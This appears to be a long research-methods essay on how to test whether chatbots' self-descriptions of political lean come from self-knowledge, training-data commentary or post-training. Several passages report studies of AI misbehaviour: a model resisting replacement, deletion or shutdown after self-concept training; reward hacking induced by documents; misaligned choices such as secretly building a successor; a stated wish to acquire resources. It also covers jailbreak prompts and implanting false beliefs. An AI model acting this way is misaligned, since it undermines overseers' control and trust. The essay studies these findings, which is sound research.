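2. In separate conversations, without web search, ask the model how often its own answers favour the left on each issue. Ask the same question about AI assistants in general and about a named rival.
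3. Ask the model on which of two issues its answers lean further left. A model that has learned to call itself neutral may answer "50%" for every issue, but here it has to choose. Blandfort and Pawar found that choices of this kind predicted behaviour better (+0.22) than direct self-reports did (+0.04).
4. Use the system prompt to tell the model that it is the rival, and repeat the questions about itself. Measure its political answers again as well, because the false name might change them.
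5. Compare the model's answers with its measured behaviour issue by issue.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Each figure is the percentage of answers that favour the left. The last two columns are alternative sets of self-reports the same model might give.

| Issue | This model, measured | Other models, measured | Self-report A | Self-report B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 80 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
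| Abortion | 70 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Gun control | 50 | 70 | 65 | 55 |
| Taxes | 70 | 60 | 55 | 70 |
| Immigration | 55 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Average | 65 | 70 | 65 | 65 |

Both sets of self-reports average 65, the model's true average, so a user who asked only about its overall lean would get the same correct answer in either case. Set A is also exactly right on three of the five issues, and its correlation with the model's behaviour is 0.58, which could be mistaken for moderate self-knowledge.

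Set A is the other models' average minus five points on every issue, so its correlation with their behaviour is 1. The five points could be a shift that makes the model look better. Set B has a correlation of 0.98 with the model's own behaviour and 0.57 with the others'. Gun control and taxes account for most of the difference, because the model differs most from the other models on those issues.

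The questions about AI in general allow a more direct check. If the model describes AI in general correctly, its answers are the figures in the third column. Researchers can subtract these from its self-reports and see whether the results correlate with the model's real differences from other chatbots. For set B, the correlation is 0.94. For set A, every result is −5, so the self-reports contain no information about where this model is unusual. When Blandfort and Pawar ran this check on their own data, all four correlations were between −0.03 and +0.05.

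Researchers can ask a model about a named rival, such as Grok. If it describes Grok's lean as accurately as its own, it may be relying on reputation in both cases. Researchers should also check whether its answers about Grok match its own behaviour better than Grok's. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this when models saw the exact factual questions and predicted a named rival's results. The predictions correlated at +0.28 with the predicting model's own results and +0.21 with the rival's. Working through a question apparently influenced the prediction, whichever model it was about.

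### Telling a model that it is its rival

Lehr and colleagues have already tried a name swap like the one in step 4. Their experiment with the invented chatbot Kingo showed that a label can change what a model prefers, and they also used the names of real rivals. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 91% of its word pairings when told that it was ChatGPT, but in less than 1% when told that it was Claude. Mentioning the name wasn't enough, since "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the same preference for GPT.

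The swap didn't always work. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no clear preference between Gemini and GPT when the researchers told it it was ChatGPT. It also strongly preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman under either name, which Lehr and colleagues attribute partly to how well known each man is. A model's description of its own politics could similarly match the reputation of the assigned name in some cases and not in others.

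If Claude called itself left-leaning under its own name but centrist when told that it is Grok, while its answers to policy questions stayed the same, its self-assessment would depend on the name. If it kept describing its own unusual positions issue by issue under every name, that would be strong evidence for the self-knowledge account. If it gave the same general answer under every name, it could be repeating what people write about chatbots in general or a reply it learned in post-training.

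A change in the answer could still come from role-playing. A model told that it is Grok may answer in character as Grok, even if it could describe itself accurately under its own name. Lehr and colleagues argue against role-playing in their own experiments because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect. But a model can also play a neutral Claude, so this result doesn't rule out role-playing. Newer models may also notice that the name is false, so researchers would have to check whether a model had accepted the name before counting its answer.

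Even clear evidence that a model is describing AI assistants in general would not show where that description came from. Blandfort and Pawar think models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them. Companies could also produce a shared picture by training their chatbots on similar example dialogues, and the models' answers would look the same either way.

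## Tracing the answer back to training documents

Researchers can look for the source of a model's self-description in its training text by counting how often a phrase appears there, checking when in training the model starts to describe itself that way, or estimating which documents made that description more likely. These methods work on existing models, but they require the training text, which the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini don't publish. Researchers therefore use open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose training data anyone can download.

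No published study seems to have traced a model's statements about its political lean back to training documents. The closest is a study of what models say about their own consciousness.

### Searching for the words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo's replies. It uses an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest passages of a reply that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data.

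If OLMo answered that "multiple independent studies" had found a left-leaning bias, a user could search its training data to see whether that phrase appears in a news article, an example dialogue or both. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the reply. The search also misses paraphrases, so the model could have learned the claim from many articles that the search wouldn't find.

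Counting a phrase across whole collections of text shows at which stage of training it is common. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) does this for four collections. Two contain pretraining text, the Pile (383 billion tokens from before chatbot transcripts were common) and Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion tokens). The other two contain post-training data for OLMo 2. One has about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, and the other has about 0.53 billion tokens of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected.

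| Phrase (occurrences per billion tokens) | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 1,737 times in the example dialogues but only 742 times in Dolma, which is about 4,000 times their size. The ordinary human phrase "I don't have time" is less common in the post-training data, so not every sentence beginning "I don't have" is more common there.

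The third row is the closest to politics, because "I don't have personal opinions" is a natural reply to "Do you lean left?" OLMo 2 could have learned this reply from its example dialogues. The preference pairs are harder to interpret because their counts include both preferred and rejected answers.

### When the answer appears

Šekrst also tested models at different points in training, using 34 checkpoints (saved copies) of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion. She then tested three later versions of the OLMo model: one trained on the example dialogues, one also trained on the preference pairs, and the finished assistant.

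One test gave each model the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "access" 96% of the probability, "opinions" 0.3% and "feelings" 0.1%. This is roughly what one would expect from ordinary English, since people often write that they don't have access to something. After training on the example dialogues, the model gave "opinions" 30%, "feelings" 25% and "access" 24%.

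The example dialogues had supplied the wording, and training on the preference pairs then made the model answer with a denial more often. When Šekrst asked it plain questions such as "Are you conscious?", affirmative answers fell from 25% to 12% after this stage, and denials rose from 44% to 61%.

The trained answer was easy to change. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to the plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

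### From "the chatbot" to "I"

Before post-training, when OLMo 2 wrote about AI, it mostly did so in the third person. Across the checkpoints, 29% of its continuations referred to an AI this way, with phrases such as "the chatbot replied". Only about 2% contained a first-person statement by an AI, and three quarters of those came when the prompt asked for a story about a chatbot. The ratio of first-person statements to third-person references rose from 0.06 at the end of the main pretraining stage to 1.95 in the finished assistant.

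This suggests how public commentary about chatbots could become a model's self-assessment. Once post-training has taught a model to write as a chatbot, it could restate a claim about chatbots that it learned in pretraining as "I may lean left", even if no example dialogue mentioned politics. Šekrst didn't test whether this happens. She showed that the model began to write as an AI, but the denials it then gave relied on wording common in the post-training data.

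The change also depended heavily on format. Chat models receive hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. The finished assistant made first-person statements as an AI in 34% of its continuations with these markers and 5% without them. A political test that omits the markers could miss most of what post-training taught the model to say about itself.

### The prediction that failed

The probability of "feelings" stayed close to zero throughout OLMo 2's pretraining, as it did in Pythia's. Šekrst had expected it to rise as OLMo 2 learned the denial from web text, because Dolma contains chatbot transcripts and the Pile has almost none. She concluded that OLMo 2 had learned the denial from the example dialogues instead, which supports the trained-response account.

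But this was a weak test of web text's influence. As Šekrst acknowledges, Dolma v1.7 only approximates the data OLMo 2 learned from. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix came from the web pages in DCLM-Baseline. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the 1B model, the size Šekrst tested, was pretrained on four trillion tokens of this mix. The web pages came from a larger pool that stops at the end of 2022, according to *DataComp-LM* (2024). Its creators left out later pages partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models.

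ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so these web pages can include only about a month of writing about it. A later training stage for OLMo 2 used Stack Exchange posts up to September 2024, but that source held only about 1.3 billion tokens. The failed prediction therefore shows that a model trained on very little text about ChatGPT didn't learn to respond like it. Training on two more years of web text might have had a different effect.

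Šekrst's finding about post-training doesn't depend on this. A small set of chosen dialogues was enough to teach the wording, with little or no contribution from web text. Researchers only began to publish on ChatGPT's political lean in January 2023, so OLMo 2 is useful for comparison with models trained on their work.

### When a self-description counts as evidence

Šekrst sets two conditions that a model's statement about itself must meet to be evidence for what it reports. One, the reference condition, is that "I" must refer to the system producing the statement. Pythia failed this condition because, when asked "Are you conscious?", it continued the text as a human speaker, such as an interviewee answering a reporter.

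The causation condition is that the state being reported must help produce the report. Šekrst compares a person who says that it is raining with a recording of the same sentence. The recording may happen to be right, but a listener can't learn today's weather from it because the weather didn't cause it to play. To test a model, one would ask whether its report would change if its state changed but the prompt stayed the same.

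If a chatbot says "I lean left" only because it was trained on studies of chatbots, "I" may well refer to that chatbot, so the statement can meet the reference condition. But it fails the causation condition, which must be met for the self-knowledge account to be true.

Šekrst found no evidence that OLMo 2's statements about consciousness met the causation condition, but she doesn't claim to have shown that they couldn't. People also learn words such as "anxious" from others, but their feelings still affect when they use those words.

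She also argues that trained denials of consciousness are no better as evidence than trained claims of it. The same would apply to trained claims of neutrality and trained admissions of bias. Political lean is easier to investigate than consciousness because researchers can measure it without relying on what the model says about itself, and they can change it.

### Estimating the effect of a document

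Training data attribution tries to estimate how much each document contributed to an answer. The most direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but doing this for every document would cost far too much. Influence functions approximate the effect from the finished model:

influence of document d = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f is the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of replying "I may lean left". L is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. The symbol ∇ means the gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes as each weight changes.

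The formula has a minus sign because training on the document would move the weights in the direction that lowers the document's loss. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would quickly make the model worse at predicting the rest of its training text. Multiplying by ∇f then gives the change in the answer's probability from the remaining movement. A positive result means that one more copy of the document would make the answer more likely.

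Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. When asked about its goals, an early Anthropic assistant replied that it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential documents for this reply were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. In an 810-million-parameter model, a top document was a page about Minecraft servers that happened to share phrases with the reply, such as "defend yourself against".

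This is the best evidence from tracing that writing about AI can contribute to what a chatbot says about itself. The researchers found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, so the large model seems to have picked up the idea without copying the words. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) also reports that the influence was spread across many documents. If political self-assessments work similarly, "I may lean left" probably doesn't come from any single study or article.

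The estimates have several weaknesses. The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only for pretrained models, so their method would miss the source of a reply that the developer had trained into the model in post-training. The method also approximates the effect of a small change to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of training without the document from the start. The researchers could also search only part of the training data. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse said they needed to search about 10 million sequences. When they had searched only documents that shared words with the reply, they had missed some of the most interesting ones.

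Word order mattered too. A document had a clear influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. For a question about chatbots, the sentence "chatbots lean left" might therefore influence the answer much more than "a left-wing slant is common in chatbots".

*Concept Influence*, a more recent method from FAR.AI, addresses some of these problems by replacing the single reply with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait. In one test, which used fine-tuning examples of insecure code, a model trained on all the examples had an "evil" score of about 1%, while a model trained on only the most influential ones scored about 10%. A political version could look for documents that make a model admit bias, whatever words it uses.

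*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the training passages that influenced a model's output. The researchers train one copy of the model to make that output more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for passages that the two copies predict very differently. Removing the top-ranked passages and retraining made the model worse at predicting the original output than removing passages chosen by other methods did. They tested this on only four outputs, using small GPT-2-style models.

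In their tests on Wikipedia text, an ordinary keyword search was better than their method at finding the single most influential passage, but much worse with literary style. A keyword search may therefore be enough to find the source of a claim about studies of chatbot bias, but not of a general habit of admitting faults.

### Repeating the trace for "I may lean left"

A political version of Šekrst's study could start by counting four kinds of phrase at each stage of training:

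| Kind of phrase | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about chatbots | "chatbots lean left", "ChatGPT is biased" | Shows how much commentary the model could have read |
| Admissions by a chatbot | "as an AI, I may lean left" | Shows whether the model could have copied an admission |
| Claims of neutrality by a chatbot | "I don't have political opinions" | Shows whether the model could have copied a neutral reply |
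| Controls | "newspapers lean left", "I don't have time" | Shows how common similar phrases are on other subjects |

A search for "I lean left" alone would mostly find people describing themselves, so it should also require a nearby phrase such as "as an AI". Researchers should count preferred and rejected answers separately. To catch paraphrases, they could also have a language model label a sample of documents that mention chatbots and politics.

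Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used a similar method to classify training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their classifier found 81% of the left-leaning documents in a sample of training data but only 59% in a set of news articles, so researchers would need to check the labels by hand.

They could then take the model before post-training and compare the probabilities it assigns to "left" and "right" after "Asked about its politics, the chatbot said that it leaned" and after "As an AI language model, I lean". As a control, they could use the same sentences about a journalist. After each stage of post-training, they could repeat these tests and also ask the model about its politics in the normal chat format.

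If an assistant says "I may lean left", the commentary account is more plausible when the pretrained model already described chatbots as left-leaning and the example dialogues contained no such admission. The trained-response account fits better if the answer appeared only after training on dialogues that contained it. A model that calls chatbots left-leaning but itself neutral might have learned the commentary in pretraining and a different reply in post-training.

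Researchers could compare OLMo 2 with its successor, Olmo 3, to see the effect of commentary published since ChatGPT. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the newer model's main web data run to 31 December 2024. Comparing checkpoints from one model can't replace this, because developers normally mix pages from different years together.

The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison with newspapers is needed as a control. In an invented example, the probability of "left" after a sentence about chatbots' politics rises from 50% in OLMo 2 to 75% in Olmo 3, while for newspapers it rises from 55% to 60%. The increase is 20 points larger for chatbots. The newer commentary could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the many chatbot replies that people have posted online. Olmo 3's developers removed duplicate pages, so researchers should count phrases in the final training data, where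 a widely copied news story may appear only once.

Even a clear result wouldn't rule out self-knowledge, since a model can acquire a political lean alongside the commentary. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 favoured the same side on each of eight policy issues before and after post-training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's main pretraining data and by 6.3 to 1 in its example dialogues. Across the models they tested, the positions in the training documents correlated with the models' own positions at 0.88 on average. However, the positions in the four sets of pretraining data were very similar, so a model would probably also match data it wasn't trained on. The study did not examine what models say about their lean.

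Results from small open models may not apply to leading chatbots. The models Šekrst studied had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models relied less on words shared with training documents, so phrase counts may explain less about larger models' answers.

A phrase can also become more or less common in training text without a matching change in the model's preference for it. "I suffer" was more than ten times rarer relative to "Dogs suffer" in the example dialogues than in Dolma. Yet Šekrst found that OLMo 2's relative preference for "I suffer" increased after training on those dialogues. Across the seven sentence pairs she could check this way, changes in relative frequency didn't predict changes in the model's preference. To find out whether commentary causes a model to say it leans left, researchers would need to compare models trained with and without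 that commentary.

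## Changing the documents or changing the model

Researchers can find out how writing about AI affects a model's answers by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes such writing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues did this to study dangerous behaviour. Nobody seems to have used this method to study what models say about their own politics.

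### Training without text about AI

Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining, a stage with longer and better documents. For one model, the researchers removed every document that matched a list of terms. A single term such as "OpenAI", "large language models" or "Skynet" was enough, while "robot" counted only alongside a negative word such as "kills". This removed 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. They deliberately made the list too broad, including terms such as "transformer" that presumably also removed some pages about electrical equipment.

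They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action was always misaligned, such as secretly building a successor that would keep the AI's own values instead of its developers' goals. They also trained two further models on ordinary web text plus synthetic (machine-written) documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. These documents showed AIs either misbehaving or behaving well in situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios had no corresponding documents.

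| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so 45% doesn't show that the ordinary model preferred misaligned actions. The important result is the difference between models. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences are somewhat uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%. Much of the difference also remained after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

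The model only picks between two described actions, so these questions only partly test behaviour. Tice and colleagues say they measure how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, which is close to self-description. A political version would need a separate measure of behaviour, such as essays.

### Asking the released models about politics

Anyone can download these models, so researchers could ask the ordinary one and the filtered one whether their answers favour the left or the right. They should use the versions from before post-training, because all the models went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations. Those conversations could put back what the filter removed, since Šekrst found that example dialogues can teach a model how to talk about itself.

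The researchers would also have to check that the filter hadn't changed the model's political lean. It may well have left the lean unchanged, because Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions match those in their training text as a whole, most of which isn't about AI. If both models leaned equally far left but only the ordinary one described itself as left-leaning, text about AI would be the likely reason.

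The training text is too old for this comparison. Nearly all of it came from DCLM, the same web collection used to train OLMo 2, so the ordinary model's training data could have included very little about ChatGPT and none of the studies of its politics, though ClimbMix, another collection used in midtraining, might contain newer pages. The two models would probably give similar answers whichever account is right.

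The filter may also have left the model unsure what an AI assistant is. The filtered model answered the researchers' personality questions more randomly than the other models did, probably because it understood less about how an AI system should behave. If it chose "left" half the time when asked about its own politics, that could be for the same reason. Asking it about a newspaper columnist's politics too would show whether it understood the question.

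Whether these models are capable enough depends on what the researchers want to learn. After post-training, both the ordinary and the filtered model scored 53% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, so they can handle a multiple-choice question about politics. Describing their own tendencies may be too hard for them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* found that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to choose as the invented characters would, but their reports of those preferences were negatively correlated with their choices. Only the 32-billion-parameter version began to report them accurately. A smaller model can report a simpler trait, since a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters could say that it took risks. An experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model could therefore show that commentary affects self-assessments, but if the model failed to report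 its own lean, that would be weak evidence about Claude or GPT.

The filtered model would be a more useful starting point. Researchers could train it on documents about chatbots' politics, and there would be little existing commentary to counteract the new claims. This would also take relatively little computing. A full training run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, but Tice and colleagues also tried adding synthetic documents only in the last billion tokens of training. Half of those tokens came from documents about well-behaved AI, and adding them cut the filtered model's misaligned choices from 31% to 3%.

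Commentary added only at the end of training may have less effect than commentary spread throughout it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. Adding the reflections only in midtraining made the model follow those values less closely than adding them from the start.

### When commentary makes itself true

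Training a model on text that says chatbots lean left could change its answers on policy as well as what it says about itself. Its self-assessment would then be true partly because of that text. Similarly, a child who keeps hearing that she is shy may start to avoid strangers, and when she later calls herself shy, she is both repeating what she heard and describing how she behaves. If researchers removed the text from the training data and both the model's policy answers and its self-assessment changed, they couldn't tell whether the self-assessment had changed because the text was gone or because the policy answers were different.

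Training a model on statements about what it is can change its choices, even when those statements express no preferences. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several ideas of what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process currently running. Another model checked that the dialogues expressed no preferences, intentions or values. Models trained to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Models trained to identify with the running process rejected a proposal to end it 52 percentage points more often. The models didn't become more protective in general, and many accepted other changes more readily.

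Training on claims of consciousness has had similar effects. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which models trained on such claims said they wanted lasting memory and disliked having their reasoning monitored, although the training text mentioned neither. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open models. To test this for politics, researchers could train a model to say "I lean left", keep political opinions out of the training data, and check whether the political slant of its essays changes.

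Ordinary commentary about chatbot bias probably has a modest effect. Tice and colleagues wrote roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario, and each one described what an AI did and why. News reports about chatbot bias surely make up far less than 1% of any model's training text, and they seldom go through a chatbot's positions issue by issue. The documents about misbehaving AI had no effect on scenarios they didn't cover, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Their models also differed only minimally on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Ordinary political text is a more likely source of most of a chatbot's lean.

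A small effect could still build up if each generation of models produced text that strengthened the lean of the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as mystical optimism or cynicism about people, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents, and persisted or faded in the rest. It grew reliably only when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own replies. They didn't test political lean, but they cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2's political bias grew over successive rounds. Their models also learned from other models' output, not from reports about those models, so a loop through press coverage remains untested.

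### Models that have read only old text

Another way to remove the commentary is to train a model only on text written before it existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, which in principle include nothing about chatbots. If the model could correctly describe its own lean on issues of that period, such as tariffs or Prohibition, the answer couldn't have come from studies of language models.

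Talkie could still have guessed from what most writers of the period thought, so researchers would need to ask it about a typical newspaper too. They would also have to explain to talkie what it is, because a model that has never read about language models will probably answer as a person, as Pythia did when Šekrst asked whether it was conscious. The prompt could describe a machine that composes replies from old books and ask whether its replies favour higher or lower tariffs.

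Some later text got into talkie's training data. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from documents with the wrong date or from modern introductions to old books. Talkie couldn't learn from a few pages about the New Deal that chatbots lean left, though those pages could affect its own politics. But the leaks show that the filter missed some modern text, so researchers should search the training data for words such as "ChatGPT" before assuming that it contains no commentary on chatbots' politics.

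Talkie's post-training is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues began with examples drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works. They then trained talkie towards replies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, the same model that called itself left-leaning in the Opper poll. They acknowledge that this training inevitably makes talkie more modern, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles afterwards. If modern models can pass on a habit of writing lists, they might also pass on a way of talking about one's own bias.

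Researchers can avoid this by using the version from before post-training. talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, offers that version and a modern twin with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on web pages. The twin's training data may include commentary about chatbots, but it also covers a different century of politics, so a difference between the two models' self-assessments need not come from the commentary.

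In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern language out of post-training as well. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from text published between 1700 and 1913. The answers in its example dialogues can use only words from an old source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still had some influence, since Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers and a language model helped choose which examples to keep.

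TypewriterLM is cleaner than talkie but less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 43%, compared with 56% for talkie and 77% for a modern Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters. If TypewriterLM described its politics wrongly, the most likely reason would be that it is a weak model. A correct and specific description would be much more informative, but it is less likely.

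### Adding documents that make a false claim

Adding commentary to the training data is easier than removing it, and researchers can choose a claim they know is false. They have a language model write thousands of articles, posts and papers in which the claim is true, then continue training the model under test on them. Suppose a model leans slightly left and is trained on documents in which several studies found that it leans right. If it then calls itself right-leaning while its essays still lean slightly left, the documents have changed its self-assessment.

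The closest existing experiment is in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues. They wrote two sets of documents about Claude. In the first, Claude often reward hacks, meaning that it exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wanted, and in the second it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. Their largest model reward hacked in 4.7% of its responses before training on the documents, 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second.

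In one of their tests, users described their background and political views and then asked the model a political question. After a simple form of post-training, models trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude were more likely to give users the answer they would like, and models trained on documents about an honest Claude were less likely to. So documents about a chatbot can change how it handles political questions, even when they make no claim about its politics. But Hu and colleagues didn't measure how the models described themselves. More realistic post-training also weakened the effects and sometimes removed them, so a test on a pretrained model could exaggerate how much commentary affects a finished assistant.

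The wording of the documents matters. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes training models on two opposed sets of about 4,600 documents each. The documents described which behaviours the authorities reward but never showed an AI behaving that way, because the model could then have simply imitated the example. A claim about political lean has to describe behaviour to some extent, but it can leave out sample answers and specific positions and state only that tests found a right-wing lean. If the model's essays then moved to the right, the model must have used its own idea of what a right-wing assistant would write.

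Researchers also have to check that the model accepted the claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this kind of training sometimes fails to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. The claim "this chatbot leans right" contradicts most of what is said about chatbots' politics in a recent model's training data. Researchers could ask the model, "What have studies found about this model's politics?" If it still answered "a left-wing lean", they could not tell from an unchanged self-assessment whether it relies on commentary.

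The documents don't have to look genuine. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B rated documents on many subjects as obviously machine-written, but its beliefs still changed after training on them. Stating the claim in the prompt would be simpler, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models give up such beliefs more easily when a user pushes back. The claim could also suggest what answer the asker expects.

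### Crossing the two changes

Adding documents shows whether commentary can change a self-assessment, but not how much the model's own lean contributes. Researchers could measure both effects with four versions of one model. They would give two versions documents saying the model leans left, and the other two documents saying it leans right. Within each pair, they would fine-tune one version to give left-wing answers on policy and the other to give right-wing ones.

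The fine-tuning is feasible. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes shifting four models' positions on six political topics by fine-tuning them on a single graphics chip. Researchers running this experiment would then ask each version many times, in new conversations without web search, whether its answers lean left, right or neither.

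The numbers below are invented. They give the percentage of replies in which each version would call itself left-leaning if only one account were true.

| Account | Documents say the model leans | Tuned left | Tuned right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentary | Left | 80 | 80 |
| Commentary | Right | 20 | 20 |
| Self-knowledge | Left | 80 | 20 |
| Self-knowledge | Right | 80 | 20 |
| Trained response | Left | 10 | 10 |
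| Trained response | Right | 10 | 10 |

When the documents and the tuning agree, the commentary and self-knowledge accounts predict the same answer, so only the two versions in which the documents and the tuning conflict can distinguish the accounts. The trained-response rows assume that post-training taught the model to call itself neutral. If it had taught the model to admit a left-wing lean, all four figures would be high. A model that fits its answer to the asker would also give similar answers in all four versions, unless the researchers varied the asker too.

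A real model would probably show a mixture, such as this invented result:

| Self-assessment: "left" (%) | Tuned left | Tuned right |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say left | 90 | 60 |
| Documents say right | 50 | 20 |

To find the effect of the documents, compare the rows within each column and average the two differences. To find the effect of the tuning, compare the columns within each row:

effect of documents = [(90 − 50) + (60 − 20)] / 2 = 40 points

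effect of tuning = [(90 − 60) + (50 − 20)] / 2 = 30 points

Here the documents change the answer by 40 points whichever way the model was tuned. If they changed it by 70 points in one column and 10 in the other, the average would still be 40, so researchers should report both differences as well as the average.

Commentary and self-knowledge both contribute in this example, but part of the 40 points could be commentary making itself true. To find out, the researchers also need to measure how often each version favours the left in essays and policy answers. Suppose the results are:

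| Measured lean: answers favouring the left (%) | Tuned left | Tuned right |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say left | 80 | 40 |
| Documents say right | 70 | 30 |

By the same calculation, the documents changed behaviour by 10 points and the tuning changed it by 40. The tuning changed the self-assessment by 30 points, or 0.75 points for each point of change in behaviour. If the documents had affected the self-assessment only by changing behaviour, they should have changed it by about 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points. They changed it by 40, so about 32.5 points of their effect did not come from the change in behaviour.

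If the documents had instead changed behaviour by 40 points and the self-assessment by 30, the ratio would be 0.75 for both. Commentary would then have caused the change in the self-assessment, but possibly only by changing the model's lean. The self-knowledge account would be right about how the model arrived at its answer, even though the lean came from what people had written.

### What the fine-tuning might teach by accident

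This calculation assumes that the tuning affects the self-assessment only by changing the model's lean. But the tuning could also teach the model what to say about itself, as a training reply that begins "As a conservative, I think" does explicitly. Researchers could have another model check every example, as Hao and Ho did, and remove any that mention left, right, bias or the assistant's own views.

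An argument for tax cuts is usually right-wing, and no check can hide that. The researchers could therefore train another version on the same arguments, presented as newspaper columns instead of the assistant's replies. If that version also began to call itself right-leaning while its own answers hardly changed, training on right-wing text would have been enough to change its self-description. The 0.75 figure would then be too high, and the direct effect of the documents would be larger than 32.5 points.

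The tuning might also push the model towards the idea "right-wing" on any subject, as the training on risky choices may have done with risk. Asking each version about other subjects would help to reveal this. A stricter test would choose the direction for each issue at random. The model might learn to favour the left on taxes and gun control and the right on climate and immigration, while the documents described the opposite leaning on each. A general push in one direction couldn't make the model report these mixed positions accurately. But tuning a model on one political topic can shift its position on others, so the researchers would have to confirm that its position on each issue had moved as intended.

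*Strangers to Themselves* reports that training can change the behaviour a model is supposed to describe. The researchers should therefore measure the political lean of each finished version rather than assume the tuning had its intended effect. The order of training also matters, because the later stage may partly undo the earlier one. The researchers could avoid this by mixing the documents and the policy answers in a single round of training, or they could run the experiment in both orders.

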